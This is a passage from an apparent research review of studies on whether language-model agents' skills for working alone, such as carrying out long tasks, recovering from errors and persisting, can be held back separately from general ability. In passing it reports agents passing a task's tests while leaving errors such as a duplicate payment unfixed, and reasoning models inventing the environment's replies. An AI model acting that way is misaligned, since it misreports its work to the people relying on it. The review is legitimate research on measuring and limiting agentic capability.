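Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since developers in a deep world would need such data less, although training on it might still improve performance on other tasks. The Anthropic example suggests that a developer can add agentic skill without getting advanced mathematics, but anyone who wants to hold autonomy back needs to get other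 abilities without agentic skill. OpenAI's models at the other end of the component are a better example of this, but they were only relatively weak at agentic work, and nobody had tried to keep them that way.

### The search for an agentic dimension

Factor analyses have disagreed about how many abilities language models have. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. In a later analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

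The ADeLe Team, which developed a method of rating test questions by the abilities they require, attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shows some sign of such change. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent once reasoning models arrived. However, the later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

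Zhu tested more directly whether agentic work has a factor of its own, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Zhu used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026, covering 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, involve paid professional work or long sequences of tool use. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the comparison with random tables supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had none of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but the factors were not clearly distinct, since two of the three pairs correlated at about 0.7.

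A test based on prediction gave a different result. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a plain average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77 percent of the variance and the three factors explained 81 percent. One general ability therefore doesn't explain all the predictable variation. But what it leaves out isn't specific to agentic work, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The advantage also reversed with another family of prediction methods, although these fitted the data less well.

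In August 2026 researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The four axes are Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA, which covers older question-answering tests. The benchmarks that define the agentic axis most purely are GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, all of which have a model work through long tasks instead of answering questions. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 33.

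This is strong evidence against putting people and models on a single scale, but much weaker evidence that models have a separate agentic ability. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles that many models fail, and little better than chance on science questions that many models get right. No single scale can fit both patterns, whether or not agentic work needs its own axis, and much of the improvement may come from this difference between people and models.

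The table is also only 6 percent filled, with about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different positions to the human groups and, on the agentic axis, to 18 older or smaller models. The results for the leading models did not change.

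Another difficulty is that the formula adds the abilities together, so strong coding can make up for missing error recovery, even though a long task may well need both. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires every ability at once, but its runs did not converge.

Benchmarks that most people would call agentic do not always group together. In a rough clustering of 27 benchmarks from Epoch's data, SWE-bench Verified was grouped with chess puzzles, while METR's time horizons were grouped with research mathematics and visual puzzles. Chess puzzles reward looking ahead, but they don't require the model to use tools or recover from failed steps. Many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, so these groupings may be partly noise.

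### Short questions as predictors of long tasks

Answers to short questions can predict agentic scores fairly well, which suggests that agentic tests don't measure a great deal that short questions miss. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted the scores of 14 models on four agentic benchmarks. For each model, they used its answers to 100 questions, which they picked from 19 ordinary tests using only the other 13 models. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.81 on average, and the predicted scores were off by about 4 percentage points. The correlation was lowest for SWE-bench Verified, at 0.67. Release dates probably explain less of this result than of Epoch's, since all 14 models came out in 2025 or early 2026.

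*APTBench* (2025) reports the opposite. It found that the scores of *base models*, which have had only the initial training on text, on three general benchmarks were poor predictors of the finished models' agentic performance. However, a few models did well on every kind of agent benchmark, which could mean that there is a general "agentic ability".

Both findings can be right. Models differed little on the general benchmarks in *APTBench*, whereas Song and colleagues picked questions on which models differed. Base models also go through further training before anyone tests them as agents, and some developers train more for agentic work than others. If that training can add agentic skill in amounts that the base model's general ability doesn't determine, the link between that skill and general ability is at least partly contingent.

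### Why correlation does not show dependence

Two abilities can correlate strongly even if neither needs the other. Suppose a model's coding skill is *T* + *a* and its agentic skill is *T* + *b*, where *T* reflects the money and effort that its developer spent, and *a* and *b* are unrelated quirks. If *T* has variance *V* across models and each quirk has variance *v*, the two skills correlate at

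*V* / (*V* + *v*).

When *V* is 2.7 times *v*, the correlation is 0.73, the same as Epoch's median. Yet if a developer cut only the agentic part of the budget, the model would lose agentic skill but no coding skill.

Something like this probably happens in practice. Krakauer notes that people in a psychological study are roughly independent draws from a population, but models are not. Each model is an attempt to improve on its predecessors, and laboratories optimise for benchmarks they know about. If every laboratory works on mathematics, coding and agentic tasks at once, the scores will rise together whether the link between these abilities is deep or contingent.

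Correlation also doesn't show which ability depends on the other. Agentic software work requires coding, but coding may not require much agentic skill. In that case, the scores would correlate strongly even though a developer could leave out the agentic skill with little loss of coding ability. A single model that reasoned and coded as well as the best but failed when left to work alone would be more informative, because it would prove that the abilities can be separated at that level. A high correlation shows only that such models are rare, perhaps because nobody has had a reason to build one.

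*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that a factor loading "records association in a fitted model, not an internal mechanism". Neither finding an agentic factor nor failing to find one would therefore settle whether agentic skill can be held back separately. Even if models differed in agentic skill for reasons unrelated to their other abilities, training that removed the skill could still damage reasoning.

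### Skills that the scores cannot isolate

Factor analysis cannot find an ability that all models share, or that all of them lack, because, as the ADeLe Team points out, such an ability explains none of the differences among them. If every model in the table were equally bad at noticing its own mistakes, no factor for self-monitoring would appear, however much it mattered for working alone. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task requires, and finds the level at which each model starts to fail. One of the 18 is metacognition, which is close to self-monitoring.

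Agentic benchmarks also require too many abilities at once to measure each one separately. Song and colleagues list which of eleven abilities each benchmark covers, and SWE-bench Verified covers nine. All four of their agentic benchmarks combine error recovery, planning and verification with coding and reasoning. A low score could come from weakness in any of these, and comparing the four benchmarks can't show which. It would take experiments to find out whether models would keep the same ranking if only the need for error recovery changed.

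The questions that Song and colleagues selected illustrate how little prediction reveals about skills. About 12 percent of the questions available to them came from tests that cover error recovery. But those tests supplied only two or three of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on each of SWE-bench Verified, its multimodal version (in which fault reports include images), and GAIA, a test of web research. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of its 100 best predictors came from tests of understanding images. Those questions predicted scores because they separated stronger models from weaker ones.

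Results on single tasks might reveal more than overall scores, because each benchmark mixes the skills together. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected such results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks, counting each combination of model and harness as an agent. It cites an earlier analysis, BenchScope, that found about five times as many dimensions in single-task results as in overall scores. The extra dimensions could include abilities that overall scores hide, but nobody has shown that error recovery or persistence is among them.

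Some low agentic scores may also be due to strict marking. Messier includes 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 separate checks each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every check. Agents completed the task in 0.17 percent of attempts, but passed 29 percent of the checks on average. In about 8 percent of attempts, they failed the task but passed at least four-fifths of its checks. A supervising lawyer might be able to finish many of those, so an agent that scores near zero working alone could still be very useful as an assistant. Krsteski and colleagues found that more lenient marking hardly changed the agents' ranking, so marking affects the apparent size of the gap much more than the correlations.

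### Statistics on behaviour

Records of agents at work give more direct evidence of these skills. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, sampled 27,803 such records, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. A language model labelled the kinds of behaviour in each step, and the researchers calculated how often each kind occurred, when it occurred and what followed it. They removed the average effects of task and harness, then ran a factor analysis on the statistics that were stable for each model and differed between models.

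Two factors described the agents' actions. A "planful" model writes out its next action at almost every step, and returns to planning after each evaluation or decision. A "deliberate" model spends much of each step analysing its latest observation before acting. Planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38, and deliberation at only 0.06. Four more factors described the agents' writing style. None of the six corresponds to error recovery or persistence.

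The correlation of 0.38 between planfulness and success is suggestive, but it accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in success, and release dates may explain part of it. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between how new a model is and how planful it is. If newness also correlates with success at, say, 0.5, release date alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 between planfulness and success.

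Planfulness also measures how often a model states a plan, not how good the plan is. A model can get a low score because it plans well once at the start and then runs a long series of commands, as GPT-5.1 did in one recorded task. And if a planful model succeeds, researchers can't tell from the record whether it would have failed with less planning. To find out, they would have to change how much the same model plans without changing its coding ability.

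## Experiments on carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors

Researchers have studied execution and error recovery by keeping the model and the task the same and changing one thing, such as the number of steps or the number of mistakes the model has already made.

### A very long sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used an easy task to test whether a model can keep working correctly over many turns. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" is 40, "chair" is -15 and "river" is 22, the correct replies are 40, 25 and 47. The list gives the model all the knowledge it needs and the named words give it the plan, so the task tests only execution.

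The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first total right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

By the task-length formula, an even chance of success at 15 turns implies an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so it must have fallen on later turns. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn separately, counting a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns.

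Larger models could carry out much longer tasks than smaller ones, even though nearly all of the models could do a single step. A single-step benchmark would not have shown this difference.

The difficulty of the steps also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same sizes of Qwen3 and found that they could keep a simple counter, adding one each time, over lengths at which they failed to keep the running sum. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or adding them alone, than at doing both. The running-sum task therefore tests mental arithmetic, which is a shared ability, as well as execution.

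### Errors that lead to more errors

The models might have got worse because the transcript was getting longer, or because it was filling up with their own mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with totals that were either all correct or wrong in a chosen share of turns, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were right. Even with a perfect transcript, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself does some harm. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of planted errors. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier ones are in the transcript. They argue that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong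 sum.

Making the model bigger solved the problem of long tasks, but not the problem of earlier errors. Three very large models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their transcript contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Similar effects appear outside arithmetic. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the beginnings of long written answers and found that errors there made later statements less accurate, separately from the effect of length. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that use software tools. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, all six became more likely to write exactly the same command again. When the models gave their most likely output, they wrote the failed command word for word in 19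 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, whatever the error message was. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command may therefore just be copying it from the transcript.

The experiment with planted errors is also close to the working test for an autonomy-specific skill. If a person corrects every wrong total before the next turn, the model always has a clean transcript, but if it works alone, its errors stay there. The three very large models did almost perfectly with a clean transcript and worse with errors in it. The ability to keep working accurately after making errors therefore looks autonomy-specific in these models.

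### Why reasoning models escape

Self-conditioning disappeared when the same Qwen3 models ran as reasoning models, in "thinking" mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Telling ordinary models to check their answers had not fully solved the problem.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the total, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

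The first half of this work offers some encouragement to people who want to hold back the skills for working alone. Knowing how to do every step is different from being able to do a long series of them, and for a time developers had models with only the first ability. But reasoning, a shared ability, solved this problem. A developer who hoped to use self-conditioning to limit autonomy would have to give up reasoning models.

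How closely the two are linked depends on why thinking helps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may avoid self-conditioning because they think about each turn afresh. The models' chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models. If this second explanation is right, the reasoning models ignored their errors rather than recovering from them. Ignoring earlier errors works for a sum, but an agent that has put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet has to go back and change it.

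Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, offer some support for the explanation based on reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and used imitation to train models to spot and correct them. The models barely improved, even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake just after catching it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to planted mistakes differing from the mistakes a model makes itself, which it encounters during reinforcement learning.

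Models still do worse on longer tasks, even when they reason. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must cause the next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, scored lower as the number of stages increased. At 13 stages, Astra scored about a fifth of what it did on short sequences, as did Fable in the Claude Code harness. Astra's score fell less in a different harness, Codex CLI. A longer sequence has more stages that can fail, so the decline doesn't show that the models got worse at each step as they went along.

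### Steps with no way back

If a model's old mistakes mislead it, the harness could hide them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested an extreme version of this idea on two puzzles, giving the models the winning strategy in advance. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of *n* pieces change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. For each move, the harness started a new conversation containing only the instructions and the current position. The models generally did better this way than when they wrote out the whole solution at once.

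However, a model that sees only the current position cannot tell that its last move was a mistake. This hardly mattered in Tower of Hanoi, because the reasoning model o4-mini had at most an 8 percent chance of error on any move with up to 12 disks, and voting among several attempts at each move corrected those errors. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time, and a single wrong move ruins the game. Voting makes errors more likely on those few moves. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 votes will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

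The task-length formula can therefore mislead, because it treats all steps as equally hard. A model can have excellent average accuracy and still almost never finish if it always fails at the same step. The hard moves also differed between models, so they are not simply the difficult parts of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model look ahead when its answers differed. The harness prompts it for the next move several times and plays that move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the harness prompts it for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and chooses the current move by vote. A bad move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to detect and correct it. With this method o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping up to *n* = 13, which takes 195 moves, whereas it had failed beyond *n*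 = 11, or 143 moves, when prompted only for single moves.

The two set-ups use the same model with the same knowledge of the puzzle, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of removing error recovery. Without recovery, the model still played most moves well and failed only at the longer games. But the model could correct itself all along by reasoning about where a move would lead. The harness had prevented this, and a different harness allowed it again.

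### Starting from another model's failure

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds software for long-lived agents, describes a test in which models take over tasks that another model has failed. Letta had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench and kept the failed attempts. Five other models then took over, with the altered files still in place and gpt-4o-mini's commands in their context.

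The five models averaged 26.3 percent on the original jobs and 11.2 percent when they took over from gpt-4o-mini. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score on the original jobs, 34.8 percent, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery despite scoring only 20.2 percent on the original jobs. Letta concludes that recovery is "orthogonal" to performance on fresh tasks, meaning that neither predicts the other.

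Five models are far too few to support this conclusion. They can finish in 120 different orders, and only five of those would match the original order closely enough to count as evidence of a link at the usual 5 percent threshold. The two rankings would probably differ somewhat even if recovery and fresh performance were fairly closely related. All the failures also came from one weak model, gpt-4o-mini. Recovering from its failures may involve different difficulties from detecting one's own mistakes, which tend to have looked right at the time.

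Some of the fall in the average may come from the choice of jobs, since Letta kept only those that gpt-4o-mini had failed. If gpt-4o-mini had solved a tenth of the jobs, and the other five models could solve all of those too, the five would have averaged about 18 percent on the remaining jobs even from a clean start. Letta also has a commercial interest in the result, and suggests in its post that agents may benefit from context management systems like its own.

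A comparison within the recovery test avoids the problem of selection. Letta gave the new models the altered files alone, the files with a summary of what gpt-4o-mini had done, or the files with its full list of commands. The models did best with the files alone and worst with the full list, even though a record of what went wrong would help a person taking over a colleague's work. Self-conditioning would predict this result, although here the errors in the transcript were another model's.

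Claude 4 Sonnet is the more relevant of the two models for anyone who wants capable assistants that work poorly alone, because it was strong on new tasks and weaker at recovering from errors. But it still ranked third out of five at recovery, which is far from being unable to recover.

### Errors that agents repair without help

Agents also recover from many errors during ordinary work, and tests that begin with a failed attempt don't include these recoveries. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked every error they could find in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. In a typical error, an agent looking for flights clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It notices one step later, then reopens the airline's site to start the search again.

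Two language models independently marked the errors, recording where each one began, where the agent showed signs of noticing it, and what would count as repairing it. Three researchers then checked every entry. Where the models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole record and settled the disagreement together. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced them.

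The agents repaired 55 percent of the errors in the desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 33 percent in the web tasks (66 of 201). GPT-5 did all the web tasks, while two Claude models and Kimi K2.5 did the desktop tasks, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of desktop and web work. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78.

Some of these repairs don't fit the definition of error recovery used here, which includes noticing the error. In 172 of the 725, the agent gave no sign of having noticed. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while, then choose the right product as it continues the task.

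Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent of its desktop errors, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, repaired 66 percent. The gap was almost the same (44 against 64 percent) on the tasks where both models and Kimi K2.5 all made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it. The newer model may still have made milder errors on those tasks. It was also better at coding and reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether recovery improved by itself or along with other abilities.

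Agents were also more likely to finish a task when they repaired every error. They completed 60 percent of such tasks, compared with 18 percent when they repaired only some errors and 21 percent when they repaired none. Errors in easier tasks are probably easier to repair, so recovery may not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems that a single unrepaired error is often enough to make an agent fail a task.

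### Failures outside the agent's control

Sometimes a tool breaks even though the agent has done everything right. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, built 830 questions that an agent could answer by calling functions, small programs that look things up in a database. The agent had 4,450 functions to search through, and every question had at least two separate solutions. The researchers disabled a function when the agent tried to use it, and sent a message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try another.

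Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy when a function failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71 to 41 percent and GPT-4o from 61 to 38. Larger models scored higher overall but lost about as much. Wang and colleagues regard the drop as a failure to adapt to feedback. Their main experiments did not include reasoning models.

The size of the search seems to explain a good part of the loss. In more than half of each model's failures, the right function never appeared in its search results. When the researchers supplied only the three functions that the question required, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy from the breakdown. It apparently understood that it needed another way and struggled to find one among thousands. Searching well is something assistants also have to do. (Qwen also tended to keep going when the researchers had removed every solution, while Llama 3.3 was readier to give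 up.)

*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of failure in a chain of calculations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed openly, the model did the calculation itself and got the right answer in all 30 runs. With three kinds of hidden failure, such as incorrect information in its context, it never recovered, and the error spread to every later stage. Its success rate after open tool failures fell to 70 percent when the same task was presented in a business setting.

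Trying again can even make things worse. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a payment that goes through although the confirmation gets lost. In 53 percent of trials under a simple rule to retry after any error, the agents repeated an action that had already worked, which in real life could mean charging a customer twice. The harness rather than the model decided when to retry, and the main study used two small Llama models, so the results are better evidence about retry rules than about how well models recover. But they show why persistence is dangerous without a check on what has already happened.

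### How much it helps to know about an error

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) in effect tested whether a developer could make a good assistant that is a poor agent by holding back only the ability to notice errors.

The researchers collected 129 errors that agents had made while doing customer service for phone companies and banks, handling scripted requests, and working with personal apps. In one, the agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reported success. For each error, they restored everything to the moment just after the mistake and had different models continue from there. The models got either no help, a notice that an earlier action had been wrong, the location of that action, or an explanation with a plan for repairing it. A model *corrected* the error if it undid the damage. For a *complete* recovery, it also had to finish the task and,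 where there was a customer, tell the customer what had happened.

| Help given | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Most of the models did almost no better when told that they had made an error, or even exactly where it was. Telling them how to fix it helped more, but they still usually failed. Some of the errors had no known solution, which lowers every figure in the table. But in the phone, banking and scripted tasks where the researchers had shown that a repair was possible, half of the models completed fewer than 10 percent of recoveries even when given a plan, and the best completed 54 percent.

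A model that can fix only 5 percent of the errors it knows about gains little from noticing more of them, which would explain these results. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest of the twelve, was an exception, which is consistent with this explanation. On the phone and banking tasks, its correction rate rose with each kind of help, from 24 percent with none to 29, 37 and 42 percent. Holding back the ability to notice errors would therefore matter most in strong models, which are also the ones people worry about.

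Poor repair hurts assistive use as well. Someone who tells an assistant what went wrong and how to fix it expects it to manage the rest, which these models mostly failed to do. Llama 3.3 corrected ten of the phone and banking errors with a plan but did not complete the customer's request in any of those cases. However, the help in the experiment was only a written message, while a real supervisor could make the repair herself.

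Dokme and colleagues also found that a model can pass a task's tests without fixing the original error. This happened in 40 of 84 runs that passed the personal-app tests, and in some cases the remaining error was a duplicate payment. Most of the models in the study were fairly small, and each attempted each recovery only once. None of the tasks was a long programming job, where a model can run tests to check a repair.

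In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on long desktop tasks. They took failed runs by GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three smaller open models, found the decision that had caused each failure, and had the same model resume between 0 and 25 steps after it, without warning the model about the error. GPT 5.5 finished at most 25.5 percent of these tasks in any of three attempts, and Opus 4.8 at most 7.7 percent. No model noticed the inherited error in more than 44 percent of runs. Here too, noticing made little difference, as the models completed the task in an average of 15.6 percent of runs where they noticed the error and 12.2 percent where they did not.

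These figures look much worse than the 55 percent of desktop errors that agents repaired in the study by Duan and colleagues, but the two studies sampled different errors. Hu and colleagues started from failed runs, so they left out every error that the agent had already corrected itself. The remaining errors were often hard to see, and half took 17 steps or more to become obvious.

The same selection complicates their comparison of models. Kimi-K3 completed 67 percent of a set of desktop tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5 percent of its own inherited errors. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5 percent of the same tasks but noticed up to 26 percent of its own. Noticing errors may be a separate skill from completing tasks, or a strong model's failures may be harder to detect because it avoids the obvious ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes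 a hypothesis similar to the second explanation, that better models make fewer errors but deeper ones that are harder for them to correct. To separate the two explanations, all the models would have to start from the same errors.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that agents operating computers lack both the tendency to recover and the ability. Prompting an agent to recover can supply the tendency, but it can't make up for a poor understanding of the screen or weak planning. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such abilities can matter. When GPT 5.1 took over immediately after an error, it completed 23 percent of desktop tasks on its own and 56 percent when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that specialises in locating things on a screen. It noticed about a third of the errors in both cases, so nearly all of the gain came from acting on the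 screen more effectively. An assistant working under supervision needs that ability just as much.

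## Experiments on persistence, self-monitoring and long-horizon planning

A lack of persistence is harder to see than an unrepaired error, which appears in the record of an agent's work. An agent that stops early looks much the same whether or not it could have done better, so researchers need an estimate of what it was capable of to tell the difference.

### Effort compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made such estimates for eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By *goal-directedness* they mean how far a model tends to use the abilities it has to reach the goal in its instructions. They measure it as

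GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *R*₁ is the best average result that the model's measured abilities allow. A model that does no better than chance scores 0. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It isn't given their heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the model is told that repeated measurements help. If it measures an 8-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each, it has about a one in five chance of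 getting them in the wrong order. If it averages nine measurements of each, the chance falls below 1 percent.

To find *R*₁, Everitt and colleagues had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors of that size to the blocks' true heights, choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recording the tower's true height.

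To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 centimetres tall, so two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. One model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres in the simulations, but its real towers average 16.2. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. Another model's real towers also average 16.2 centimetres, but it measures less accurately, even when that is its only task, so its simulated towers average 16.2 as well. It scores 1 because its real towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows, while the first model could have built taller ones with the ability it has.

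The other three tasks work the same way but involve more abilities. In one, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements it could list, how accurately it could evaluate them, and whether it could pick the best. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task adds measuring the blocks.

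### Where the effort ran out

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly when they had to take measurements. The shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers using only the single measurements.

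The models might have measured less because longer conversations confused them. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation, which was at least as long as when the models did the whole task on their own. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception. The check resembles assistive use, since the researchers decided what came next and the model only had to do each part properly. Low persistence apparently hurt performance more when nobody divided up the work for the models, as one would expect if persistence is a skill specific to autonomy.

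GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that didn't fully use its ability. It was nearly perfect at building the towers it was told to build when that was its only task. But when it also had to work out which towers to build, it did no better than models that were worse at building, so its goal-directedness was lower. Across the eight models, Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between ability and goal-directedness. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

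However, eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the formula could make one harder to detect. If a model happens to do unusually well on the separate ability tests, *R*₁ comes out too high and its goal-directedness too low. Such random errors make ability and goal-directedness look less closely related than they are.

Two further tests come closer to persistence in the ordinary sense. In the *falling-tower test*, a model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapses when it reaches a certain height. The model can then give up or start again. Ranking the models by the height they reached gave much the same order as ranking them by goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models. The other test counts how many times a model measures a block when its only task is to estimate the block's height. Each new measurement changes the estimate less than the one before, so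 the count shows how long the model keeps going as the returns diminish. The ranking by this count also matched the one by goal-directedness, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the measuring command, so a high count isn't always a sign of persistence.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Some of the shortfall is therefore a disposition that prompting can change, and developers write similar instructions to keep coding agents going. The rest may be a disposition that comes from training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which discourages measuring the same block ten times. If so, low persistence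 may be a by-product of making good assistants and need not reflect any loss of ability.

The results are from March and April 2025 and cover a single simulated environment. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but excluded them because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. This is a serious gap, because persistence and reasoning ability seem most likely to go together in reasoning models.

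### Not trying or not knowing

A model can also seem to lack commitment to a goal because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such mistakes inside a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to cross a grid of walls and open squares, one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text at every step, so it did not have to explore. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest routes and found that it made more mistakes as the grids got larger and the walls denser.

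Arghal and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The decoded maps got about 70 percent of squares right. They usually placed the goal and the model within a square or two of their true positions, but showed walls imprecisely. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

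The figure probably overstates how much the faulty picture explains. In open space, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even a random move would often look correct on a mistaken map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer where their probes had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The probes may have found information that the model doesn't use in that form.

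The model's behaviour alone gave some evidence that commitment to a goal can be imperfect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

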